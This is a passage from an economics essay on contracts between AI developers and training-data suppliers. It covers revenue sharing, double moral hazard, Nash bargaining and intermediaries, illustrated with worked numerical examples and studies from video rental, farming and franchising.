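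When the computer offered people playing the retailer a revenue-sharing contract with coordinating terms, they ordered 64 units on average, or 69 if they had already played under another contract. They ordered about 42 when offered a plain price.

People playing the supplier did less well. Their terms led the computer to order only about 50 units, even though the software showed them what it would order before they committed. An order of 50 yields about 89% of the maximum joint profit, compared with 75% for an order of 37.5, so they captured roughly half of the possible gain. They set the unit price too high. It should have been about 1, well below the production cost of 3, but the median supplier charged 5 at first and 3 with experience. Katok and Wu conclude that suppliers were unwilling to take on enough risk, and add that setting two terms is harder than setting one.

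A labelling firm would probably have the same reluctance, with much more at stake than a student's $19. But negotiation may help. Katok and Wu describe a follow-up experiment by Wu in which people played both roles and gradually agreed on more efficient contracts that split the profit more evenly.

### Checking the revenue

A supplier paid a share of revenue has to know what the revenue is. Cachon and Lariviere suspect that the cost of finding out is one of the main reasons revenue-sharing contracts are rare. Disney's agreement required Blockbuster to report rentals daily for every copy in every store. Disney could audit the accounts twice a year, and Blockbuster had to pay for any audit that revealed an underpayment of more than 5%. Many smaller shops could not join such schemes because they lacked the necessary computer systems.

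Even so, Disney sued Blockbuster for $120 million in 2003, alleging that the chain had failed to account for missing tapes, sold others too early and charged Disney improperly for promotions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Sues Top Video Chain*.

An auditor could easily check an AI developer's total revenue, but revenue from one model is harder to check when a single subscription covers several models, or when the model is a feature of an office program. The developer could also steer customers towards models on which it owes the data supplier nothing. Cachon and Lariviere raise the same worry about shops, which might recommend a rival product whose revenue they keep in full.

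The gain from revenue sharing has to justify this checking, and it can be small. When extra units lose value at a steady rate, as in the batch example, a plain price achieves 75% of the maximum joint profit. Competition among the buyers raises that figure. In one of Cachon and Lariviere's examples, with five shops selling fairly close substitutes, a plain price achieves 95.4%, so a better contract could add less than 5% of the maximum. If a labelling firm sells similar data to five rival developers, the gain from revenue sharing may be less than the accountants' fees.

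### The developer's own effort

The developer also decides how much to spend on research, computing, safety testing and sales. It pays for these alone but shares the revenue they bring in. The firms' joint profit is highest if the developer keeps spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar of revenue. A developer that keeps only 1 − *s* of that dollar stops earlier. Cachon and Lariviere prove this in general for effort that the contract cannot specify. The developer spends the jointly best amount only if *s* = 0. The supplier then has to sell at cost for the developer to buy the right quantity, so it earns no profit unless it can also charge a fixed fee.

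Suppose that spending *x* on improving the model adds 12√*x* to revenue, on top of what the data bring in. Joint profit is highest when *x* is 36, which adds 72 in revenue. If the supplier receives 40% of revenue, the developer spends only about 13, which lowers joint profit by 5.8. The firms gained 16 by getting the quantity right, so sharing is still worthwhile. But if the same spending adds twice as much revenue, 24√*x*, the loss rises to 23 and a plain price would have been better.

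Cachon and Lariviere therefore advise against revenue sharing where the downstream firm's effort strongly affects demand. They argue that it suited video shops because customers chose tapes from a shelf with little help, while cars and home appliances need a salesperson. AI developers are an extreme case, since their research and computing largely determine what a model can do. Safety testing is also part of this effort to the extent that developers do it to win customers, so a contract meant to improve the data could weaken the checks on the finished model.

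Small shares cause much smaller losses. In the example, the loss grows with the square of *s*, so a 5% share would cost the firms only 0.09. The developer's incentives depend on the total share it gives away, so thirty suppliers with 1% each would weaken them as much as one supplier with 30%.

### Charging for expected revenue

Cachon and Lariviere offer a remedy, their Theorem 5, for the case where the developer has no unit costs of its own. The supplier charges a fraction of the revenue that the developer *should* earn if it makes the right effort, instead of what it actually earns. In the notation used here, with *x\** for the best level of spending, the total charge for *q* units is

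*sR(q, x\*)* + (1 − *s*)*cq*.

The developer keeps all its actual revenue, and the charge doesn't depend on what it actually spends, so it chooses *x\**. Its profit is then (1 − *s*)[*R(q, x\*)* − *cq*] − *x\**. The last term is fixed, so the best quantity for the developer is again the best for both firms.

In the example with 12√*x*, the expected revenue from 8 batches is 96 + 72 = 168. With *s* = 0.4, the developer pays the supplier 67.2 of that revenue plus 19.2 for the batches, or 86.4 in all. The developer spends 36 on the model and buys 8 batches, which gives the maximum joint profit of 100.

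Setting the charge takes far more information than the simple revenue share, which required only unit costs. The firms have to know how much revenue each quantity of data would bring in and how much the developer ought to spend. They would also need a separate price schedule for each developer, because revenues differ. Few people could estimate such a schedule for a model that doesn't exist yet, and an error in it would change how much data the developer buys. The charge is in effect a quantity discount, and Katok and Wu cite a laboratory experiment by Ho and Zhang in which neither quantity discounts nor fixed fees were significantly more efficient than a plain price.

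The remedy restores the developer's incentive by ending the supplier's stake in what the model earns, but that stake made revenue sharing attractive for curation. The remedy therefore cannot motivate effort by both parties. A labelling firm that skipped the second lawyer's check would collect the same 86.4 as one that did both checks.

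## Hidden effort by supplier and developer

A revenue share can lead a developer to buy the right quantity of data, but it does not ensure that either firm works hard enough. The supplier can skimp on curation, and the developer can skimp on research, safety testing or sales. Economists call this *double moral hazard*. It also occurs between landlords and tenant farmers, and between restaurant chains, which maintain the brand, and the franchisees who run the kitchens.

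Most of the evidence comes from those trades, but the theory is more general. Its main result is that when two firms share the revenue from their joint work, at least one of them will put in too little effort, no matter how they divide it.

### The best share for two firms

Let *x* be the supplier's curation effort and *y* the developer's effort on everything else. Revenue is *x* + 2*y*, in millions of dollars, so a unit of the developer's effort brings in twice as much as a unit of the supplier's. Effort costs the supplier *x*²/2 and the developer *y*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A court can verify the revenue but not either party's effort.

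A company that owned both firms would increase each effort until the cost of a little more equaled the revenue it added. For curation, the extra cost per unit is *x* and the extra revenue is 1, so the efficient level is *x* = 1. The same reasoning gives *y* = 2. Revenue is then 5, the efforts cost 0.5 and 2, and the joint surplus is 2.5.

Separate firms each bear the full cost of their own effort but get only part of the revenue. A supplier with share *s* chooses effort *x* = *s*, and the developer chooses *y* = 2(1 − *s*). The joint surplus is then 2 + *s* − 2.5*s*², which is highest at *s* = 0.2.

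| Supplier's share | Curation (efficient level 1) | Developer's effort (efficient level 2) | Joint surplus | Percentage of efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.875 | 75% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% |

The best share achieves 84% of the efficient surplus but only 20% of the efficient curation. It raises the surplus by just 0.1, or $100,000, over no revenue share, and any share above 40% leaves the firms worse off than no share. A fixed fee can move money from one firm to the other, but it doesn't change either firm's effort, because neither can change the fee by working harder.

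A labelling firm on a flat fee still does some curation, despite the zero in the first row, because the developer can check part of it and might not hire the firm again. It is therefore better to think of *x* as the extra care that the developer has no other way to obtain.

If revenue is *ax* + *by*, where *x* is the supplier's effort and *y* the developer's, the firms' joint surplus is highest when the supplier's share is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). When the two firms' efforts are equally productive, the supplier gets half the revenue and each firm makes half its efficient effort. When the developer's effort is ten times as productive, the supplier gets about 1%, and the firms achieve 99% of the efficient surplus with 1% of the efficient curation. A contract can therefore be nearly perfect for the two firms and still induce almost no extra care with the data. The surplus figure doesn't count any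 harm to outsiders that such care would have prevented.

### Ten suppliers

Suppose instead that ten equal suppliers each do a tenth of the curation, at the same total cost as before, and split the 20% share equally. Each supplier gets two cents of every dollar its work brings in, so it puts in 2% of its efficient effort. The developer still gives up 20% of its revenue and cuts its effort to 1.6. The joint surplus falls to 1.94, less than the 2.0 the firms would make without a revenue share.

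The best total share is now only about 2.5% of revenue. Each supplier gets 0.25% of revenue and exerts 0.25% of its efficient effort. The arrangement adds about $1,200 to a surplus of $2 million, which is less than the legal fees would be.

The same thing happens inside a supplier. A revenue share gives the owners of a labelling firm a reason to supervise their contractors, but contractors paid by the hour still have no stake in the revenue. If Mercor received 2% of a model's revenue and split it all equally among its 30,000 contractors, each would get less than 0.0001% of the model's revenue.

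Dilution is less of a problem when each supplier's share of the pool depends on its own measured contribution, as it is meant to under the Swedish music licence.

### Why no other division works

Instead of a fixed percentage, the firms could agree on a bonus for reaching a certain target, or on a share of revenue that rises as the model sells more. Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that none of these arrangements solves the problem of hidden effort.

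Under a smooth sharing rule, a firm has the full incentive to work only if its pay rises by a dollar whenever its effort adds a dollar of revenue. Giving both firms this incentive would require paying out two dollars for every added dollar of revenue.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out in full the longer argument needed to rule out bonuses and sudden cut-offs. Suppose the firms agree on the efficient efforts, but revenue comes in at 4.9 instead of 5. The supplier could have caused this by cutting *x* from 1 to 0.9, saving 0.095, or the developer could have caused it by cutting *y* from 2 to 1.95, saving about 0.099. Revenue doesn't show which firm cut its effort, so the contract has to penalize both, each by at least as much as it could have saved. Those penalties add up to about 0.194, but there is only 0.1 less revenue to share, so at least one penalty must be too small, and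 that firm will cut its effort.

The argument also limits what a contract can achieve. For each dollar of revenue lost to a small cut in effort, the supplier saves *x* and the developer saves *y*/2. The contract can divide only that dollar of loss between them, so *x* + *y*/2 cannot exceed 1. Efficient effort would require a total of 2. Percentage shares always reach the limit, since *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1. Iwata proves more generally in *Team production and constant share* that constant shares do as well as any rule that pays out exactly the team's income. So in the example, no division of the revenue can produce a surplus above 2.1.

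### An outsider who takes the difference

Holmstrom's proof requires the two firms' shares to add up to exactly the revenue. If a third party can keep some of it, the contract can impose penalties on the firms that total more than the revenue lost.

Border gives a simple rule of this kind. In the example, the supplier gets 1 and the developer gets 3 if revenue reaches 5, and both get nothing if it falls short. The outsider keeps the rest. The supplier's efficient effort costs it 0.5 and the developer's costs it 2, so each firm gains by making that effort and would lose its whole payment if it cut its effort even slightly. Both firms make the efficient effort if each expects the other to. Neither can profitably reach the target alone, so if each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing.

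The outsider also gains if the model just misses its target. It gets 4.9 for a near miss and 1 if the model reaches the target, so it could pay the supplier 2 to do a slightly worse job, and everyone but the developer would be better off. After a miss, the supplier and developer would want to cancel the contract and keep the 4.9. A model's revenue also depends partly on luck, so a supplier that did everything right could lose its pay because a rival released a model in the wrong month.

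Holmstrom uses the idea to explain why firms with outside owners have an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide everything among themselves. A developer's shareholders can serve as the outside party for its staff, but not for a contract between the developer and a data supplier, because they own one of the two parties.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the theorem does not always hold when team members are risk-averse. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor, produces efficient effort in some teams without an outsider. With two firms, a poor result would mean that one lost everything and the other collected, which is hard to imagine in a data licence.

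Measuring more than revenue is a more promising solution. *Joint Production in Teams*, a paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, shows when a contract can generally achieve efficient effort without an outsider or impossible fines. The number of separate measures of output must exceed the total number of kinds of effort divided by one less than the number of parties. Two firms with one kind of effort each therefore need at least three measures, and two firms with three kinds each need at least seven. Several measures help because a lapse by the supplier can affect them differently from a lapse by the developer, and the contract can then take money from the firm at fault and give it to the other. Test scores on the data could provide some of these measures.

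### Why a straight percentage is common

Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, ask why firms that share revenue so often use a fixed percentage and offer many partners the same terms. In their model, revenue is partly random and both firms care only about the average. A fixed percentage can then be the best possible contract, and adjusting it for each partner may bring little or no benefit.

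The result assumes that the two efforts affect revenue only through one combined quantity, such as *x* + 2*y*. Under any contract, each firm's effort then depends on how much its expected pay rises with that quantity. A percentage share of revenue can create the same incentives as a more complicated contract, and a fixed fee can adjust the total payment.

Kim and Wang (1998), in *Linear contracts and the double moral-hazard*, point out that paying a percentage of revenue is only one of many contracts that do equally well. Suppose that luck moves revenue up or down by as much as 2, with every amount in that range equally likely. At the best achievable efforts, revenue averages 3.4. Instead of 20% of revenue, the developer could pay the supplier a bonus of 0.8 whenever revenue exceeds 3.4. Curation that adds 0.1 to revenue would raise the chance of the bonus by 2.5 percentage points. That is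 worth 0.02 to the supplier, exactly what it would earn from a 20% share. Both firms would make the same efforts as under the 20% share.

*Optimal Contract under Double Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Cong and Zhou, 2021) studies contracts in which one party can never receive less than zero, a term that a labelling firm with little cash might insist on. If a certain condition on the costs and the randomness holds, a family of contracts combining a threshold, a bonus and a share above the threshold can produce the same efforts as the best percentage share. If the condition fails, no contract can produce those efforts without leaving the protected party extra profit.

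Kim and Wang's second objection is that if one party is even slightly risk-averse, the best contract is unique and nonlinear. This contract does not approach a fixed percentage as the risk aversion shrinks towards zero, so the simple theory does not explain why percentages are so common. Lafontaine and Slade (2013) confirm in their survey, *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, that linear contracts are the rule in practice.

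*Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) offers a better explanation for revenue sharing, based on how little the firms know about each other's options. Suppose the supplier gets 20% of revenue and no fixed fee, and the developer knows of one way of curating the data that would earn the supplier $1 million after costs. The supplier may have other methods unknown to the developer, but it will use one only if it earns at least as much. The supplier's share must therefore average at least $1 million, which means that revenue must average at least $5 million and the developer must receive at least $4 million on average. A bonus paid when revenue passes a threshold does not guarantee this, because the supplier could collect the full bonus when revenue barely passes it. The developer could also delay some sales until the next year to keep revenue below the threshold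 and avoid paying the bonus.

In their basic model, one party decides whether to provide an input and the other then does the rest of the work, much as a supplier delivers data before the developer trains on them. The best contract gives the second party the largest share that still makes it worthwhile for the first to provide the input. Suppose that curation costs the supplier 5, and that the developer knows how to use the data to build a product that costs 40 and brings in 100. A 5% share would cover the supplier's cost if the developer were certain to build this product. But the developer might find another that costs nothing and brings in only 56. To be sure of covering its cost, the supplier needs about 8.9%. At that share, the developer makes the same profit from either product, and the supplier gets 5 even from the cheaper one.

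In this model, the supplier can only provide the input or withhold it, whereas a real supplier can also deliver bad data. Carroll and Bolte extend the result to several levels of input, but a straight percentage is then reliably best only if there is enough uncertainty about both parties' behaviour.

They also describe a case in which a percentage fails. Without the input there is no revenue. With it, revenue falls between 0 and 1 half the time, whatever the second party does, and between 1 and 2 the other half, depending on that party's effort. The best contract gives the first party everything up to 1 and the second party everything above it, with a fixed fee to balance the two. The second party then makes the efficient effort, and the first still has a reason to provide the input. (Holmstrom's theorem does not apply because the first party cannot cut its effort slightly.)

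For some data, careless curation may mainly cause failed launches, while the developer's work determines how well a successful model sells. It might then make sense to pay the supplier first, up to a cap. The supplier would lose money if the launch failed, without taking a cut of every later sale if it succeeded. But once revenue was safely above the cap, the supplier would gain nothing from improving the data further.

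### Evidence from a laboratory and from farms

In *Contract Choice*, Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let people playing an employer choose between a revenue share, a fixed wage, and a wage with a voluntary bonus. A large majority chose the revenue share, which also produced the highest joint earnings. Employees received about 47% of the earnings overall.

These employers had no work of their own to neglect, and the experiment capped the employee's effort at 20 units. A share of about 27% was enough for a self-interested employee to reach the cap. Without the cap, the efficient effort would have been 74.5 units, but the same share would still have produced only 20. So the experiment shows that people will readily offer a revenue share, but its design removed most of the difficulty of using one to motivate effort.

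The best field evidence comes from Uganda, in *Moral Hazard* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019). The researchers worked with BRAC, a development organisation that rented plots of about half an acre to young women and gave them seeds and training. All 304 tenants signed a contract that let them keep half their crop. The researchers then randomly divided the villages into three groups. Tenants in the first group kept the original contract, and BRAC raised the share to 75% in the second. Tenants in the third kept 50% but also received a cash payment at harvest, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a larger share from the effect of having more money.

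Tenants on the original contract grew crops worth $95 on average, adjusted for local prices. Those with a 75% share grew crops worth $56 more, an increase of about 60%. The cash payment had little effect. The tenants with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertiliser and owned about 30% more in farm tools. They also planted riskier crops, which Burchardi and colleagues estimate accounts for about half of the extra output. A data supplier might similarly favour finding material that could make a model a commercial success over checking that material.

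The study has some weaknesses. Nearly a quarter of the tenants in the comparison group had no crop measurement in the first season, although the result holds under various assumptions about the missing plots. In the second season, BRAC told tenants about their new terms three months late, which probably weakened the effect.

Burchardi and colleagues had agriculture students visit the plots before harvest and assess the plants in sample squares, because a tenant who owes half her crop has a reason to hide some of it. When the researchers used the tenants' own reports instead, the estimated effect was much smaller.

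The result supports the basic claim that a larger share produces more effort. But these tenants already received half the crop, each plot had one farmer, and a farmer can see what fertiliser does to her maize within months. None of this is true of a firm that supplies 1% of the data for a chatbot. Burchardi and colleagues did not test anything like a move from a flat fee to a 1% share, and they did not study how a smaller share affects a landlord's effort.

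The gain also went entirely to the tenants. Bocconi University reports that their income rose by 140%, while landlords' income fell by 20%. The landlords lost because a quarter of a $151 crop is worth less than half of a $95 crop. A developer that raised its supplier's share could also lose money even if joint profit rose, unless it lowered the fixed fee.

### Evidence from franchising

Franchising is closer to a data contract because both sides have continuing work to do. The franchisor maintains the brand and receives a royalty on sales, while the franchisee runs the outlet and keeps the rest.

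Risk is another reason to limit a party's share. In the standard model that Lafontaine and Slade use, only one party makes an effort, and its best share is 1/(1 + *rσ*²), where *r* measures its dislike of risk and *σ*² measures how much sales vary by chance. If *rσ*² is 4, the best share is 20%. By this reasoning, a small labelling firm should take only a small share of a new model's revenue, because that revenue is so unpredictable.

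In all but two of the franchising studies that Lafontaine and Slade review, higher risk went with more franchising. They call this a puzzle. The formula implies that a riskier business should rely less on franchisees, who bear much of the risk, and more on company outlets run by salaried managers. The studies had to use rough measures of risk, such as swings in sales or the proportion of outlets that closed, so the formula may still be right about an individual firm. But the formula is weak support for any particular share in a data contract.

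*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) contains the most worrying result for data buyers. It covers 127,111 hygiene inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Before January 1998, customers rarely saw the scores, and company-owned chain outlets scored about one point higher out of 100 than franchised ones. At Burger King the gap was 4.89 points, about the penalty for keeping food at the wrong temperature.

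Jin and Leslie's explanation is that a franchisee keeps the savings from a dirty kitchen but shares the damage to the brand with every other outlet. Customers who fell ill at one Burger King would avoid the others too. The franchisees had a much larger stake in their sales than a salaried manager would, yet took less care over something customers could not see. A data supplier with a small share of revenue is in a similar position, and customers can't easily see how well it filtered hazardous text.

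Restaurants then had to show a hygiene grade in the window. The average score for all restaurants rose from 76.77 to 89.62, and the gap at Burger King shrank to 0.1. A change in the scoring rules in 1997 may account for part of the overall rise, but it would not explain why the gap between the two kinds of outlet closed. The franchisees' share of revenue hadn't changed, but their customers could now see how hygienic each restaurant was.

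### When users supply data too

The revenue share that suits a first contract may be wrong a year later, because using a model generates new data. Gurkan and de Véricourt study a related problem in *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*. In their two-period model, a firm without machine-learning skills hires a provider to build an algorithm for its product. Customers use the product, their data improve the algorithm, and the better product attracts more customers. The provider's effort is hidden, and the extra data change how much that effort matters in the second period.

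If effort improves accuracy more when data are plentiful, the firm sets a lower price than it otherwise would. This brings in more users and data, which gives the provider more reason to work. If effort improves accuracy less when data are plentiful, the firm sets a higher price. The firm's profit can fall if the product collects too much data from each user, presumably because the provider then has little reason to improve an algorithm that the data will improve anyway.

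Here the firm that builds the algorithm makes the hidden effort, so the result does not apply directly to a data supplier. But user data can change the value of a supplier's work in the same two ways. Records of millions of real conversations might replace some of the answers that a labelling firm used to write. They might also make expert labelling more valuable, since someone has to decide which conversations went well.

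In the two-firm example, if user data halve the revenue from each unit of curation, the supplier's best share falls from 20% to about 6%. If the data double that revenue instead, the best share rises to 50%. A contract that fixes the share at 20% for five years would give the supplier too much in the first case and too little in the second, and the firms would have to renegotiate after the developer already had the supplier's first batch of data.

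## How bargaining sets the supplier's share

In the two-firm example, joint surplus is highest when the supplier gets 20% of revenue. But each firm bargains for its own profit, and at that share the developer earns more than twice as much as the supplier, so the supplier will ask for a larger share. The share they agree on depends on what each would have without a deal and on whether they can also negotiate other terms.

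### The Nash bargaining solution

A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if there is no deal, and its gain is whatever a deal gives it beyond that. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. If they have $10 to divide and would otherwise get nothing, they take $5 each, because any other split gives a smaller product than 5 × 5. If one of them would have $4 without a deal, a deal adds only $6 in total. They split that $6 equally, so that party gets $7 and the other gets $3.

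Nash derived the rule from four axioms:

- The parties never settle for an agreement if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
- If their positions are identical, they get the same payoff.
- Measuring one party's payoff in different units, or from a different starting point, does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen does not change it either.

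For a broad class of problems, maximising the product is the only rule that satisfies all four. Dropping the second axiom allows for unequal bargaining power. The parties then maximise

(supplier's gain)^*α* × (developer's gain)^(1 − *α*),

where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the supplier's power. If the parties can also pay each other money, the supplier gets the fraction *α* of the total gain. The number stands for things like patience and negotiating skill, and it is hard to estimate before the deal is done.

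### A share alone, and a share with a fee

Suppose neither firm can earn anything without the other. At a share of *s*, the supplier's profit is 4*s* − 3.5*s*² and the developer's is 2 − 3*s* + *s*², in millions of dollars. If they can negotiate only the share, a share of about 0.31 maximizes the product of their profits. The supplier then earns 0.90 and the developer 1.17, for a joint surplus of 2.07.

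If the supplier and developer can also agree on a fixed fee, they choose a share of 0.2 because it gives them the largest total to divide, 2.10. The developer pays the supplier a fee of 0.39, which leaves each firm with 1.05.

The fee raises the joint surplus slightly but cuts the supplier's curation effort by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.2. This may be worse for people whom careless data would harm, because the joint surplus doesn't include their losses. The fee also reduces the developer's profit by 0.12, so the developer would have a reason to limit negotiations to the revenue percentage if it could.

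| Supplier's bargaining power | Share agreed without a fee | Joint surplus | Share agreed with a fee | Fee paid by developer | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2.05 | 20% | −0.45 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 31% | 2.07 | 20% | 0.39 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 52% | 1.84 | 20% | 1.23 | 2.10 |

If the contract has no fee, the revenue share has to both motivate the two firms and divide the money between them, and a single share cannot do both well. A powerful supplier gets 52% of revenue, which leaves the firms with less than the 2.0 they would make with no revenue share. If the developer also pays the supplier a fee, the share stays at 20% and bargaining power affects only the fee. But when the supplier's power is below about 31%, the fee is negative, so the supplier has to pay the developer and may not have the money.

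A disagreement payoff of zero also favors the supplier, because many developers could buy the same data for a flat fee without the extra curation. Such a developer makes $2 million before paying that fee, and its profit falls as *s* rises, so it will refuse any revenue share on top of the existing fee. A 20% share costs the developer $560,000 and is worth $660,000 to the supplier after the cost of the extra curation, so both gain only if the flat fee falls by an amount between those two figures. With equal bargaining power, the fee falls by $610,000 and each firm gains $50,000.

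### Fine-tuning games

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse the same kind of negotiation between a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. The two first bargain over how to share the revenue. The model maker then decides how much to invest in the model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to improve it further. In their illustration, the model maker gets 80% of revenue and raises performance to 21. The specialist raises it to 25, which brings in revenue of 25, so the model maker receives 20 and the specialist 5. Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, working out the specialist's best investment first, then the model maker's, and then the share.

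The supplier can take the place of the model maker in their paper, and the developer can take the place of the specialist, although the paper is not about training data. The two-firm example is then a special case of their model. The analogy is loose because a specialist can test the model it receives before investing, while a developer may be unable to tell how much its data have been curated.

In the example, the developer earns most when the supplier's share is zero, and the supplier earns most when it is 4/7, or about 57%. Above that, the developer cuts its own effort so much that the supplier receives less money despite its larger share. A share is *Pareto-optimal* if no other share would make one firm better off without making the other worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that when each firm's profit has a single peak, the Pareto-optimal shares are those between the two peaks, excluding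 any that give a firm less than it would get without a deal. Here, that means every share from 0 to 57%. If the firms can add a fee, only 20% remains Pareto-optimal, because any other share leaves them less total profit to divide.

Laufer and colleagues compare several ways of choosing a share within the range, which they treat as proposals for what the parties should do, not as predictions. In the two-firm example, maximising joint profit gives the supplier 20%, the Nash solution gives 31%, and maximising the smaller of the two profits gives 38%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each firm gets the same fraction of its highest possible profit, gives 24%. Revenue is highest when the supplier's share is zero, because the developer's effort is the cheaper way to improve the product.

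They also find that most of these solutions share revenue even when one party's costs are far higher than the other's. Suppose the developer's effort is ten times as productive as the supplier's. Joint surplus is highest when the supplier gets about 1% of revenue, but the Nash solution without a fee gives it about 25%, which lowers joint surplus by 6%. The supplier gets this much because the product cannot exist without it. Few data suppliers are in that position, since a developer with thirty suppliers loses little if one leaves.

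When there are several specialists, Laufer and colleagues sort them into three groups. *Contributors* improve the model before selling it, *free-riders* sell it as it is, and *abstainers* stay out. A specialist's group depends on whether its share of revenue would cover its costs even if it did not improve the model, and whether the first bit of improvement would pay for itself. It contributes if both conditions hold, free-rides if only the first holds, and abstains if neither holds. If only the second holds, it contributes when enough work would make the product profitable, and otherwise abstains.

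The second condition is hard to meet for data. A supplier with a share *s* gains from its first dollar of extra curation only if that dollar brings in more than 1/*s* dollars of revenue, which is $5 at a 20% share and $100 at 1%. In the two-firm example, the first unit of effort costs almost nothing, so even a firm with a tiny share takes a little care. Real checking costs money from the start because someone has to hire the reviewer, so a supplier with a small share might do no extra curation. A publisher with an existing archive could easily become a free-rider, since it has almost no costs to cover before it starts collecting revenue.

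### A data chain with fixed quality

*Pricing Mechanism in Information Goods* (Li and Wang, 2018) describes a supplier that provides data to a developer, such as a digital map for a navigation app. The supplier also gains something extra from each person who uses the app, because it receives records of their journeys. Neither firm has any cost per user.

Suppose that the amounts users would pay for the app are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that each user's data are worth $20 to the supplier. The table applies Li and Wang's formulas to this case, with profits in dollars per potential user.

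| Contract | Price of the app | People who buy it | Supplier's profit | Developer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sets a price of $40 per user | $70 | 30% | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Firms bargain over the share (30%) | $50 | 50% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Firms bargain over the share (25%) and the app's price | $40 | 60% | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 60% share, and supplier pays developer $8 per user | $40 | 60% | 21.6 | 14.4 | 36 |

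The first contract leads to double marginalisation. The second avoids it, but the developer still sets the app's price too high because it ignores the $20 that each extra user brings the supplier. If the two firms also bargain over the app's price, they correct this, and the Nash solution then splits the profit equally. The supplier earns no more than it would by naming its own price, and Li and Wang point out that data firms tend to post prices on their websites.

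The last contract is Cachon and Lariviere's coordinating contract with a negative unit price. It also requires two numbers, but its share determines how the money is divided. In the two-firm example, the fee did that, and the share provided the incentive.

Li and Wang conclude that the supplier has no reason to hide what the returning data are worth. But when their proof calculates the profit of a supplier that hides this income, it leaves the income out. In the second contract, a supplier that concealed the $20 would negotiate a 50% share instead of 30% and earn $22.50 instead of $17.50. The Nash solution assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, so a supplier with private income can exploit a developer that wrongly believes it knows the supplier's payoffs.

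The larger limitation for curation is that Li and Wang take the data's value as given. It can be uncertain, but neither firm can raise it. Even the last two contracts in the table only produce the right price for an app built on the map the supplier already has.

### Buyer power and the originality penalty

In the model in *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), suppliers choose how carefully they work. The suppliers are many creators who each estimate the best answer to a user's question. Part of the error in each estimate is specific to the creator, and effort reduces it. The rest comes from a shared influence, such as a fashion, a prejudice or reliance on the same chatbot, which affects some creators more than others. Original creators are those it hardly affects. An AI developer combines the estimates, and its revenue equals the precision of the result. The developer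 sets a price per unit of effort for each creator, and the creators then decide how much effort to make.

Suppose a developer buys effort from a single, fully original creator. Each unit of effort adds 1 to revenue, and *h* units cost the creator *h*²/2, so the efficient effort is 1 and the joint surplus is 0.5. At a price of *p* per unit, the creator supplies *p* units and the developer's profit is *p* − *p*². A price of 1 would produce the efficient effort but leave the developer with no profit. Profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where the creator supplies half the efficient effort, the developer earns 0.25, and the creator earns 0.125 after the cost of effort. To get more effort, the developer would have to pay a higher price for every unit, including those the creator already supplies at 0.5.

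Less original creators come closer to the efficient level of effort. When many people make the same mistakes, another careful estimate adds little, so the efficient effort from each is low. If the developer cuts back on that effort, the value of the missing effort rises steeply, so the developer soon stops cutting. Dai and colleagues show that in a very large crowd of equally unoriginal creators, each makes about 79% of the efficient effort, compared with about 50% for an original creator. They call this difference the *originality penalty*, although original creators may still earn more per unit.

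If the result also holds for data suppliers, a developer with buying power would most underpay a labelling firm whose experts make independent judgements. It would underpay a firm less if that firm were one of many whose contractors all consult the same chatbot. Dai and colleagues measure accuracy, not safety, so the underpayment matters for safety only where independent reviewers catch dangerous errors that the other firms' contractors share.

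The problem can grow as models improve, because unoriginal creators rely on them more, which makes their work more alike and less valuable to train on. Dai and colleagues assume that the developer pays everyone the same price, because it is hard to verify who is original when buying in bulk. If unoriginal creators outnumber original ones by nine to one, the price can end up no higher than 0.1, even though a unit of original work may be worth close to 1. Original creators then leave, and the model's precision reaches a limit that no amount of unoriginal data can raise. They call this the "curse of precision". The result depends heavily on the single price and on the developer considering only immediate profit. A developer that could recognise original work and pay more for it would keep its best suppliers.

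### An intermediary with a two-part tariff

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once, somewhat like the music societies and the Internet Licensing Collective. It uses a *two-part tariff*, meaning a price per unit plus a lump sum. The unit price equals the full value of a creator's last unit of effort, so each creator puts in the efficient amount of effort. Nash bargaining with unequal power sets the lump sums, which divide the surplus between the developer and the creators. The intermediary splits the creators' share according to how much each contributed, which favours original work.

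In the single-creator example above, the unit price is 1 and the creator makes the efficient effort of 1. If bargaining power is equal and neither side has an alternative, each should get half of the 0.5 surplus. The creator therefore receives 1 for its effort and pays back a lump sum of 0.25. Its profit is 0.25, twice what it earned when the developer set the price, and the developer's profit stays the same.

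Dai and colleagues call the creator's lump sum a "base subsidy", but in this case the creator pays it. They argue that the developer should not run such a tariff itself, partly because sellers would be suspicious of a buyer that demanded money up front. An intermediary could reduce that suspicion by deducting the charge from its payments to sellers.

The tariff works only if the payment can depend on effort, which Dai and colleagues call a critical premise. They argue that AI companies already pay for verifiable stand-ins for effort, such as tests that code must pass, scores against a detailed rubric, and confirmed credentials. These would be little help with the supplier that promised checks by two lawyers and did only one, because its answers might still score well and its lawyers' credentials would be genuine. Dai and colleagues also assume that the intermediary knows every creator's costs,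 originality and alternatives.

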